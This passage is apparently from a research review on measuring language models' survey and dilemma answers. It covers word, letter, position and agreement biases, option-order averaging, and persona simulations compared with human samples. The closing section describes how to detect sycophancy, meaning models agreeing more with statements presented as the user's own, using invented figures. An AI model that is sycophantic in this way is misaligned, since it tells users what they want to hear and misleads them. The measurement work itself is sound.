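An average bias therefore depends on which dilemmas the researcher chooses, and a low value doesn't always mean that the wording has little effect. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had almost no bias due to the word, which is fairly good evidence that the wording hardly affects it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a low bias, but only three of its dilemmas were near a tie. The fitted equations suggest that it has a substantial push toward the word "no" and a smaller one toward the first option, but that its answers to most dilemmas are too one-sided to show them. This reading is tentative because only three dilemmas were informative.

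Huang tested the equations by predicting how Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted parts due to the word and position were −0.44 and −0.37, and the observed parts were −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have worked better than the equations. The idea that bias peaks near a tie has better support than the particular values of m and s.

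If the same holds for personality questionnaires, biases there should be large, because the models that Meyer and colleagues tested mostly scored near the midpoint.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. When "yes" came first, the bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Claude Opus 5.

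Reasoning didn't help every model or reduce every part of the bias. At its highest reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position bias (from −0.13 to −0.02) but kept its lean toward the word "no". GPT-5.4 mini's bias went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's bias on yes-no questions stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 throughout, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Yes-no answers alone would not have shown that reasoning affected Luna.

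A model may not reason even when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of requests, so comparing "no reasoning" with "low effort" mostly compares answers given without reasoning in both conditions.

The biases can also change even when the settings stay the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of position bias in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, under the same model name and with reasoning off. The overall bias on the same questions stayed at −0.27. Huang couldn't identify the cause, which may be in the software the provider runs around the model. A published bias measurement for a hosted model may therefore be out of date within weeks.

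### A stance that survives the correction

With the biases removed, the models still distinguished clearly between dilemmas, and rewording the rating question changed their answers relatively little. For a given dilemma, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of the question, depending on the configuration. Its range across dilemmas was 1.35 to 1.98, out of a possible 2.

Huang also asked the models to state in their own words which course they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other language models classified the 23,035 responses. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them, and they never disagreed on which one. In each of the 21 configurations with free-text data, the choices correlated with the ratings across dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. The correlation with the stance from the yes-no questions was also 0.87. The three methods thus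 put the dilemmas in much the same order, despite their very different formats.

A correlation doesn't show that the methods agree on the level of support. A model could be more favourable to every action in its free-text answers than in its ratings and still have a correlation of 1. But a model that answered only by word, letter or position would be unlikely to order the dilemmas the same way in all three formats. On some opinion surveys, by contrast, models' answers become nearly uniform after a correction for option order, as the next section describes.

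The choice of models may explain part of the contrast. Huang also tested two small open-weight models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's ratings varied by 0.40 between equivalent versions without reasoning, about twice the worst value in the main panel, and by 0.18 with reasoning. Nemotron 3 Nano's ratings varied by only a moderate 0.20, mainly because it rated nearly every action close to the midpoint and so didn't express much of a view.

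The stability might also be specific to these dilemmas. Two of them, about a vet, often triggered refusals, so each main comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas. The 1.35 million requests don't make up for the small number of dilemmas, because repeating a question gives little information about how a model would respond to a different one. In simulations, the study's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time, so the small effects deserve some caution.

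The text of each dilemma also stayed fixed while the questions about it changed. A model that is consistent across questions could still change its stance if the same story were told differently. The dilemmas come from published research, so the models' training data may well have included them, along with common opinions about them. A stance learned that way would stay the same however the question was worded, but the models might not have learned a comparable stance for an unfamiliar case.

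## Experiments that shuffle the answer options, and why the answers flatten

The models in Huang's study kept clear moral stances after the corrections for words, letters and positions. In an earlier experiment with census questions, a similar correction left almost no clear preference among the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 language models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. The questions cover facts such as sex, age, health insurance, disability, work and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those that about 3.2 million people gave in 2019.

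The researchers tested 43 models, some added in a 2024 revision, including base models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3 and instruction-tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. Each prompt consisted of a question, its options labelled A, B and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, rescaled to add up to 100%.

They measured how evenly each model spread its answers with normalised entropy. For k options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, it is

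H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The normalized entropy H is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. For people's answers, it varies a lot between questions. People split almost evenly on sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. With the options in the usual order, a base model's entropy was about the same for both questions. Entropy varied far more between models than between questions, and it rose with model size. How evenly a model spread its probability therefore seemed to depend on how it handled the format, not on what the question was about.

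### A preference for the letter "A"

To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the options in every possible order while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They defined A-bias as the average probability of choosing "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. With two options, an unbiased model has an A-bias of 0 and a model that always picks "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

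Because "A" always came first, the apparent preference for "A" could have been a preference for the first position. A further experiment on five model families shuffled letters and positions independently. Both letter and position affected the answers to most questions, but the preference for the letter "A" was generally stronger, especially in small models.

The researchers suspected that small models favour "A" because English sentences often begin with it. They replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common opening word, and the small models switched to "I". With labels such as "R", "S" and "N", label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew, so neutral labels alone are not enough to get an unbiased answer.

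### What averaging over orders removes

The adjusted response is a model's answer distribution averaged over different orders of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used every order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For models from OpenAI, which charges per query, they used at most 50.

Suppose two models answer the question "What is this person's sex?" The first picks option "A" 90% of the time, whichever answer it labels. The second also leans toward "A" but has some preference for "male".

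| Model | "Male" when it is option A | "Male" when it is option B | Adjusted share for "male" | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "A" whatever it means | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Leans toward "A" and "male" | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.97 |

The correction works well for the first model, which had no view to recover. The second model still favors one answer 60/40, but its entropy is 0.97, which would look the same as 1 on most graphs. Entropy falls slowly at first as answers become less even. It is still 0.88 at 70/30 and drops to 0.47 at 90/10. Answers described as "nearly uniform" can therefore include moderate preferences.

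You don't always need to try every order. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that for a question with k options, k orders are enough to cancel position bias if each option appears once in each position and each position adds a fixed amount to the probability. The second model fits the fixed-amount assumption, since its answers are 60% plus or minus 30 points. But the assumption can't hold in general, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%.

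Huang's logistic equations avoid this problem by adding the preference and the push from the format before converting the sum into a probability. On that scale, the second model has a preference of 0.67 for "male" and a push of 1.52 toward "A". Without the push, it would answer "male" 66% of the time, rather than the 60% that averaging gives. If the push were 4 and the preference stayed the same, the model would answer "male" 99% of the time in one order and 3% in the other, for an average of 51%. Averaging can therefore flatten a real preference when the push is strong.

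If a small model has an extreme bias toward option A, evenly spread answers after adjustment are therefore weak evidence that it has no preference. The larger base models provide better evidence because their answers were often close to uniform in the original order, before any averaging.

Averaging also doesn't make an answer correct. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work on knowledge questions, where averaging each order with its reverse mainly made answers more stable, sometimes because the model kept choosing the same wrong option. It also cites a conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three options, which fits Huang's finding that bias peaks near a tie.

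### How close the adjusted answers are to people's

After adjustment, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size. The earlier rise with size disappeared, so it had come mostly from format biases. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. Their answers were still generally more even than people's, and departures from an even split weren't consistently toward the census.

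Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the distance between a model's adjusted response R and the census distribution C with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(R‖C) = R₁ log(R₁/C₁) + … + Rₖ log(Rₖ/Cₖ)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Replacing C with a uniform distribution gives the model's distance from random answering, which equals (1 − H) log k. On average, every model's answers were closer to uniform than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

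The measure makes this result look somewhat worse than it is, because it heavily penalises a model for giving probability to an answer that few people choose. Suppose 95% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 75%. In percentage points, the model is slightly closer to people (20 points away) than to an even split (25 points away). But its divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.23 from people and only 0.13 from an even split. GPT-4 might therefore have done better than 6 out of 25 on a simpler measure.

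But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers repeated the analysis on about 1,500 questions from US opinion surveys and 2,300 from international ones, using the similarity measures of earlier papers. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every remaining model's answers were again closer to uniform answers than to those of any human group. On the census questions, eight other versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household, made little difference.

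The base models gave nearly even answers when asked the sex of "this person" and when asked whether the person gave birth last year. Since the prompt doesn't describe the person, 50/50 is the best estimate of their sex, but it is a poor estimate of whether they gave birth.

In another test, each model filled in the whole census form question by question, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these forms from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without the adjustment.

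### Why flat answers seem to represent particular groups

Researchers often compare a model's survey answers with those of different groups to find out whose views the model represents. Flat answers can make this comparison misleading. Suppose 55% of one group and 90% of another answer "yes", and a model gives 50/50 because it ignores the question. Its divergence is 0.005 from the first group and 0.51 from the second, about a hundred times larger. The model seems to represent the first group much better, but only because that group is almost evenly divided.

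Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in all the surveys they examined, the more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the better the models seemed to represent that group. The groups ranked in much the same order across different models.

This casts doubt on some earlier conclusions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that language models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the surveys they used, the first three groups spread their answers across the options more evenly than other income, ideology and religion groups. Widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of the marital-status and age groups. The match may therefore be no evidence of whose writing was in the training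 data.

Santurkar and colleagues also found that training on human feedback moved models toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that format biases could have caused this too, but the evidence is less clear because three heavily trained chat models didn't follow the usual pattern before adjustment. The argument also applies only to models with fairly flat answers, since a model that strongly favours particular options can't match a group merely because the group is divided.

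### Two kinds of flat answer

The personality scores near the midpoint that Meyer and colleagues found are flat in a different sense. Entropy describes how a model spreads its answers to one question, while a trait estimate averages over many. The following invented respondents answer a balanced questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Respondent | Normalised entropy | Bias b | Trait estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
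| Spreads answers evenly over all five options | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Always picks "neither agree nor disagree" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always picks "strongly agree" | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Picks 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed ones | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks 3, 4 or 5 equally often on forward items and 1, 2 or 3 on reversed ones | 0.68 | 0 | 4 |

An even spread of answers always puts the trait estimate at the midpoint, but other answer patterns can put it there too. The second and third respondents are completely predictable. The last is quite unpredictable on any single item but still has a clear trait.

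Real models can combine these patterns. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes how models with no persona answered a six-item psychological scale. Of the five options, they chose the midpoint 60% of the time and one of the two ends the rest of the time. The entropy of their answers was 1.24 bits out of a possible 2.32, compared with 2.20 for people, so people's answers were more even, the reverse of the census result. The variance didn't reveal this difference because the answers at the two ends offset the concentration in the middle.

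Shuffling the options doesn't remove agreement bias, as the algebra for reversed answer scales showed. If a model picks "agree" 80% of the time wherever it appears in the list, its adjusted response is still 80% "agree", and a researcher would mistake that for an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for order and labels but not for agreement, so their result doesn't show what would remain of a model's opinions after that correction.

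Shuffling does provide some evidence about a preference for the word "yes", though, because several census questions take "yes" or "no" as an answer. Shuffling the options doesn't remove a preference for either word, so a strong one would have made the adjusted answers uneven. The base models' answers were close to even, so the models probably had no strong preference for "yes" in this format. A weaker one is possible, since an entropy of 0.97 is consistent with a shift of ten percentage points toward one answer.

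### Token probabilities and written answers

A chatbot may start its reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first token may not match what it goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C* with six instruction-tuned models and 414 opinion questions, each in ten option orders. They compared the most probable option letter with the answer in the written reply. The two differed in 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, because Llama 2 7B refused about half the questions in writing while its token probabilities still favored an option.

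The first token can also follow the prompt's format too closely. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was "C" about 85% of the time. Its written answers were much more evenly distributed.

Written answers were usually less sensitive to order. Under the least restrictive instructions, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's choices across the ten orders was 1.19 when measured from the first token and 0.41 when measured from the written answer. Some of that stability may come from the model refusing the same questions every time. Mixtral refused less, and its written answers were less stable than its first-token answers (0.68, compared with 0.52). A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first token already matched its written answers.

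A larger comparison supports the objection. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict the political answers of real survey respondents from short descriptions, using eight methods of getting an answer. They presented the options with or without letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the four sets of answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write out one valid option. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters did poorly with every method.

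The objection is strong for the instruction-tuned models in the census study, which may have shown smaller format biases in their written answers. It matters much less for the finding that base models answer almost uniformly, because a base model has no habit of opening with "Sure" or refusing, and an option letter is a natural continuation after "Answer:".

### Written answers still depend on order

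Written answers also show order effects. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They changed each question in ten ways, including adding typos, paraphrasing, reversing the list of options and removing "don't know". They repeated each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 short interviews.

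All nine models favoured the last option. Moving the first option to the end by reversing the list made Llama 3.1 8B choose that option more than 20 times as often. A preference for high numbers could explain part of this. In the paper's main example, the wording moves but the numbers stay in order, so "very important" changes from 1 to 5.

Not all newer models lean toward the last option. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that grade texts on a five-point scale, with the scores listed in different orders. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B hardly favoured any position. A correction that assumes the same direction for all models would make the bias worse in some of them.

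In the World Values Survey experiment, larger models also moved toward the centre of the scale when the researchers added a middle option, and on 11-point scales every model except the smallest chose the middle significantly more often than any other option. Shuffling can't remove this preference if the model chooses the middle option for its meaning. The preference would also push trait estimates toward the midpoint without spreading the answers evenly.

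Larger models gave steadier answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original answer distribution exactly on more than half the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on fewer than 5%. But this test favours models that always give the same answer. With 25 repetitions, a model with a constant 60% chance of choosing one of two options would get exactly the same count twice only about 12% of the time. Part of the small models' apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore sampling noise.

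### Newer models often answer too uniformly in the other sense

In many recent studies, simulated respondents all give the same answer, which is the opposite of the problem in the census study. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites both a study in which ChatGPT personas' answers varied less than people's and the census study, in which the simulated answers had higher entropy than people's.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. They then gave it personas and opinion questions with five options, and repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57% of the combinations, the answer never changed. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum.

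Other studies found similar results. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated answers about retirement had an average entropy of 0.58 out of a possible 1.95 when respondents were given only a minimal demographic description. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that when asked whether a shopper would buy, most models either gave the same answer every time or reversed the human pattern.

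The two findings can both be true of the same model. A model that always picks "A" gives identical answers when the order is fixed, but its answers are spread evenly across the options once the researcher averages over orders. So a study has to state whether it measured the entropy of answers in a single order or of answers averaged over orders. The entropy in a single order can also be unstable. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), changing only the order of the options, such as Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, could dramatically change how evenly a simulated population split.

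Shuffling can bring out differences between personas as well as format bias. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt, then pooled the answers. Democratic and Republican personas differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. If the models had been responding only to format, the pooled answers should have become uniform and the personas more alike.

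The pooled answers also moved toward the distribution that the same model gave when asked how people would answer. Jang and colleagues measured this with total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For Qwen3-8B, the distance from its own description fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and the distance from uniform was 0.36. For Qwen2.5-7B, the final distances were 0.38 from its description and 0.45 from uniform. Both models' answers were therefore closer to the description than to uniform, but only by 0.07.

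Asking for a description also gave better estimates of public opinion. GPT-4o's descriptions were 0.22 from the real survey results on average, while its pooled persona answers were 0.46 away with a fixed prompt and 0.36 with varied prompts. The model evidently has information about what people think that its individual answers don't show. But a description of public opinion isn't the model's own opinion, so this result doesn't settle whether the model has one behind its flat or repetitive answers.

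*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions to score instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets of human answers. A score of 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than uniform. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. These scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that even the best model is closer to uniform than to people. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts 66/34, the model scores 40 but is 6 points from people and 16 from uniform. A score of 40 can come from answers that are too concentrated or too even.

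Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions did up to 40 points better where people mostly agreed, but worse where people were most divided. One would expect this if tuning makes answers more concentrated. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used token probabilities for the base models and written descriptions for the tuned ones.

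A test with a much newer OpenAI model suggests that shuffling no longer does much to flatten answers, at least when the model has a persona. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas run on GPT-6-sol chose their first and second preferences from the original options of human surveys. On seven comparable questions, their answers differed from people's by an average of 31 percentage points in the original order and 33 points when each persona got the options in a random order. On a housing question, 98.8% of the personas put a dedicated supply of housing among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people.

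## Comparisons with human respondents on the same survey

Many persona studies compare simulated and real answers option by option, which can't show whether the models agree too much. A survey with reversed items can show this if the researcher also has the answers of the people who took it. The researcher puts each person's profile (age, job, education and so on) in the prompt and has the model fill in the same questionnaire. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a paper on simulated respondents, describes such studies as assuming that each simulated answer is a random draw from the people who fit the profile, so that many draws together should approximate the population.

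Human answers to the same survey help measure agreement bias mainly by providing a baseline. Subtracting the human average removes the part of the bias estimate that comes from items being easy to endorse.

### Thirty-seven models and 263 Lithuanian employees

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey that Šarkauskaitė had run for a master's thesis in spring 2020, in which 263 Lithuanian employees rated 68 statements on four scales: work performance (18 items), attitudes toward change at work (18), engagement with change (15) and engagement with work (17). The researchers picked 100 of these employees, keeping the original mix of men, women, managers and non-managers, and gave their profiles to 37 models. Each profile had eleven fields, including sector, time in the job and how relevant the person had found recent changes at their organisation. Each model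 answered all 68 items in one reply, in Lithuanian, with instructions to use the full scale and not to adjust answers to look good.

Thirteen items are reversed, five about attitudes toward change and eight about engagement with it. On these two scales, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė converted every answer to a range from 0 to 1 and left the reversed answers unflipped. With F and R as the averages for forward and reversed items, their agreement index is

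index = (F + R)/2 − 0.5

The index is the earlier estimate of the bias b, divided by 4 because a five-point scale is four points wide. The shift is the model's average index minus the average index of the 263 people, divided by the standard deviation of the index among those people. A shift of +1 means the model's average is one human standard deviation above the human average.

The shifts ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The mean and median were both +0.24, and 29 of the 37 models were above zero. If the index is roughly normally distributed among people, the median model agrees more than about 59% of people do, Nova 2 Lite more than about 90% do, and Claude Sonnet 5 more than about 30% do. So most of these models are well within the human range.

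Gemini 3 Flash (+0.91) and GPT-5.4 (+0.89) came closest to Nova. The only models below zero were the six Claude models, MiniMax M3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Huang also found the largest leans toward "no" in Claude models, but much of that lean was tied to the word "no" itself, which isn't an option on these scales. Small differences between models don't mean much here, because the average index of 100 real people would have a standard error of about 0.1, and eleven of the models were within 0.2 of zero.

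Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried to correct the answers of six models through the prompt. One prompt instructed the models to use the extremes, to vary as a real person would and not to be too agreeable. The answers spread out, with the models picking the ends of the scale 10% of the time instead of 4%, but the average shift rose from +0.21 to +0.33. With another prompt, which included the complete answers of three real respondents, the average shift was +0.18. Without the correction, the six models' shifts ranged from −0.35 to +0.69, so the averages don't show whether the instruction affected models with opposite leans in the same way.

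### Small shifts that hide larger ones

In October the two researchers published a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, of 47 generative models (models that write their answers as text), 11 of them newer than the first audit. The median agreement shift was again small, at +0.21, but this time the researchers also reported forward and reversed items separately. In the same units, the median was −1.20 for forward items and +1.40 for reversed ones. Compared with people, the typical model agreed less with positive statements about change and more with negative ones.

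These two differences nearly cancel in the agreement index, but they add up in the trait estimate, which uses (F − R)/2 and comes out about 1.3 units too low. The typical model's main error is therefore answering too close to the middle of the scale. The median model chose the midpoint 38% of the time and an end of the scale 3% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for people. Employees in this sample were mostly positive about change, so a model that answers closer to the midpoint looks less positive on both kinds of item.

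The models' answers still depend on the content of the items. In August, the researchers had 31 models answer for the same 30 people 20 times each. Answers to forward and reversed items correlated negatively in every model, averaging −0.52. By contrast, the correlations were positive across the default models that Meyer and colleagues tested without personas, where the trait varied little.

### Models that return only probabilities

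The second audit also covers fourteen decision models, a type of model that became available through a common interface in September and October 2026. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of questions, and returns a probability for every possible answer instead of writing text. Decision models are commercial products that use the first of the two methods the opening section describes for reading a model's answer.

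For the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", a decision model called Jev 1.13 assigned one respondent probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% for the five answers from "never" to "always". With the answers scored from 1 to 5, the weighted average is 3.15, which the researchers rounded to 3. Running all fourteen models for 100 respondents cost $1.27, and no model could refuse a question or produce an unreadable answer.

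But this cleaner format didn't reduce agreement. The shifts ranged from −0.27 for Clef Omni to +3.54 for Solar Decide Flash, with a median of about +1.1. The following table shows some of them. The keying gap in the last column is the average answer to forward items minus the average answer to reversed items, before flipping the reversed answers. It is large when a respondent treats the two kinds of item differently.

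| Respondent | Agreement shift | Shift on forward items | Shift on reversed items | Keying gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Median generative model | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 | 1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, written answers | +0.53 | −0.66 | +1.71 | 1.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision version | +1.48 | +0.78 | +2.18 | 1.45 |
| Kev 4B | +1.57 | +0.18 | +2.95 | 0.96 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 | 0.21 |
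| Jev 1.13 | +1.01 | +1.10 | +0.92 | 1.72 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 | 1.05 |

### Misreading the item or agreeing with it

A general tendency to agree should raise the answers to forward and reversed items by the same amount. Misreading a reversed item, for example by overlooking a "not", should change only the answers to reversed items. *Probable but Not Valid* uses this difference to interpret the shifts.

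Microsoft-Decision-1 is the clearest case of misreading. It agrees slightly less than people do with forward items, but its average on reversed items is 6.2 standard deviations too high. On "I usually resist new ideas", people average 1.86 out of 5 and the model averages 3.86. If the model would match people when it reads the item correctly and give the mirror image, 4.14, when it reads the item as positive, it would have to misread the item about 88% of the time to average 3.86. Its answers to reversed items also resemble people's more closely when the researcher flips only the people's answers, which isn't true of any other model in the audit.

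Solar Decide Flash shows the other pattern. Its answers are more than three standard deviations too high on both kinds of item, and hardly anyone in the human sample would agree that much. The profile also makes little difference to it. Changing a respondent from manager to non-manager or back moved its scores by 0.12 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. A general pull is the natural explanation, whether toward "agree", high numbers or later options. (Equal shifts should have left its keying gap near 2.00. The gap of 1.05 probably also reflects forward items from the other two scales.)

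The cases in between are harder to classify. The audit attributes almost all of the shift in Kev 4B and four other decision models, including Microsoft's, to reversed items and considers misreading the better explanation. But a model that avoids strong answers can produce the same pattern without misreading anything. Let b be a pull toward "agree" and c the distance that caution moves answers toward the midpoint. In a sample that mostly agrees with forward items and disagrees with reversed ones, the shifts are:

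forward items: b − c

reversed items: b + c

If the shift from agreement (b) equals the shift from caution (c), the forward items don't move and the reversed items rise by 2b. Kev 4B's shifts correspond to b = 1.57 and c = 1.39. The median generative model has c = 1.30, so Kev 4B may combine ordinary caution with a fairly strong tendency to agree. It almost never used the ends of the scale and chose the midpoint 43% of the time.

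Uncertainty could have a similar effect. Most of the decision models spread their probabilities more evenly over the options on reversed items than on forward ones. An even spread over five options averages 3, so a model that is merely uncertain about a reversed item will average higher than people who disagree with the item.

Neither caution nor uncertainty alone explains Microsoft-Decision-1's answers, because either could raise an average of 1.86 only as far as 3. Another possibility is that the model ignores the direction of every item and mildly agrees with all of them. Profiles of people who dislike change would help distinguish this from misreading reversed items. Given such a profile, a model that misreads reversed items would tend to disagree with "I usually resist new ideas", while one that agrees with everything would still agree.

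This one model doesn't show that misreading is the usual cause of agreement bias, since Meyer and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out negated items.

GPT-6 Luna is the only model in the audit with both a text version and a decision version. Its agreement shift was +0.53 when it wrote its answers and +1.48 when it returned probabilities. The audit groups the decision version with the models whose shift comes mostly from reversed items, which is correct when the comparison is with people. But the decision version's answers were higher than the text version's by 1.44 on forward items and only 0.47 on reversed ones, so misreading explains little of the difference between the two versions.

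The format may not be the cause either. The profile was in Lithuanian for the text version and in English for the decision version, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both use the same underlying model. The text version could also take its earlier answers into account, while decision models seem to treat each item almost separately. When the researchers split the questionnaire into three requests for one decision model, Tev1 4B, 98% of its rounded answers stayed the same.

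### What one sample and two scales can establish

The zero point of the index is the average of 263 people whom Šarkauskaitė reached through professional and personal networks. Three quarters were women, most were under 40, and they answered during Lithuania's first Covid lockdown, when change at work was hard to avoid. Measured agreement bias in people can more than double from one survey panel to another, as the opening section described. A sample that agreed more readily would lower every model's shift by about the same amount, and a shift of +0.24 could easily disappear. The order of the models would stay the same, and the results for Solar Decide Flash and Microsoft-Decision-1 are too large for this to matter.

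The index also rests on only 13 reversed items, all about change at work. If a model attributes mixed feelings about change to employees more often than employees report them, the index will count this as agreement bias. Reversed items on unrelated subjects would show whether a model agrees too much in general.

Language could also matter. When the models in the August audit answered for 30 of the people in both Lithuanian and English, the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between languages. Repeating the questionnaire in one language changed it by only 0.05 points. The two audits show that models can differ greatly in agreement on the same survey, but the typical size of the shift may be specific to this survey.

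### Replacing people with models

In a simulated survey, the effect of an agreement shift on a scale's score depends on the share of reversed items. By the equation for a scale score, 44% of any agreement bias remains in the score for the attitude scale, which has five reversed items out of 18. Almost none remains for the engagement with change scale, which has eight out of 15. The other two scales have no reversed items, so all of the bias would remain, and nobody could detect it from the answers. A researcher might then conclude that employees are more engaged with their work than open to change, when the difference in scores comes only from the share of reversed items in each scale.

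Increasing the simulated sample from 100 to 10,000 employees makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the bias, and the standard error calculated from the simulated answers doesn't include that bias. Combining several models would help only if their biases cancelled, and in the August audit most of the models were biased in the same direction.

A shift that is the same for every respondent leaves correlations unchanged, so the size of the agreement shift is a poor guide to whether simulated data are useful for studying relationships between variables. In the October audit, the researchers fitted a formula to each set of simulated answers to predict work performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real people. A formula fitted to other real people explained 28% of the variance in performance. The formula fitted to answers from Jev 1.13 explained 30%, although its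 agreement shift was +1.01. The formula fitted to answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which had a shift of only +0.21, did far worse than guessing the average for everyone. In GPT-5.4 mini's answers, attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75, twice the human value of 0.37.

Simulated answers can also match the human average without matching individual people's answers. Thirty of the employees rated "I don't like changes" at 2.07 on average, with answers from 1 to 4. GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, so it got the average right but lost nearly all the differences between people. Gemini 3 Flash's answers varied much more, but mostly according to how relevant each person had said the changes were. One woman who had reported little relevance answered 3, but the model answered 4 or 5 for her every time. It had overinterpreted one line of her profile, though a researcher who saw only that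 it agreed might suspect agreement bias.

Such errors are hard to avoid because profiles contain little information about how someone will answer. A statistical model that used the same profile fields and the answers of 163 other employees predicted individual answers only 1% better than a forecast that ignored the profile. No language model in the October audit outperformed that forecast.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that researchers can use models in a pilot study to suggest the direction of an effect, but not in place of a human sample. Subtracting a known agreement shift would at least correct the averages. But the shift varies between models, and apparently even between two versions of GPT-6 Luna, so researchers would first have to measure it by giving the same questions to real people.

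## Agreement with statements and agreement with users

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt didn't include a user's opinion of the statements. In a conversation, users often give their own opinion, so a lean toward "agree" may be agreement bias or sycophancy. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the statement the same and vary whose opinion it is.

Suppose a model responds to "Cities should ban cars from their centres" and to the opposite statement, in three versions each. These numbers are invented:

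| Who holds the statement | Agrees that cities should ban cars | Agrees that cities should not ban cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 70% | 50% |
| The user | 85% | 65% |
| The user's neighbour | 75% | 55% |

When the statements are attributed to nobody, the two agreement rates add up to 120%, so the model has an agreement bias of 10 percentage points on each statement. Attributing a statement to the user adds 15 points, and attributing it to a neighbour adds 5. The model therefore agrees more often when a statement is presented as someone's opinion, and the increase is 10 points larger when that person is the user.

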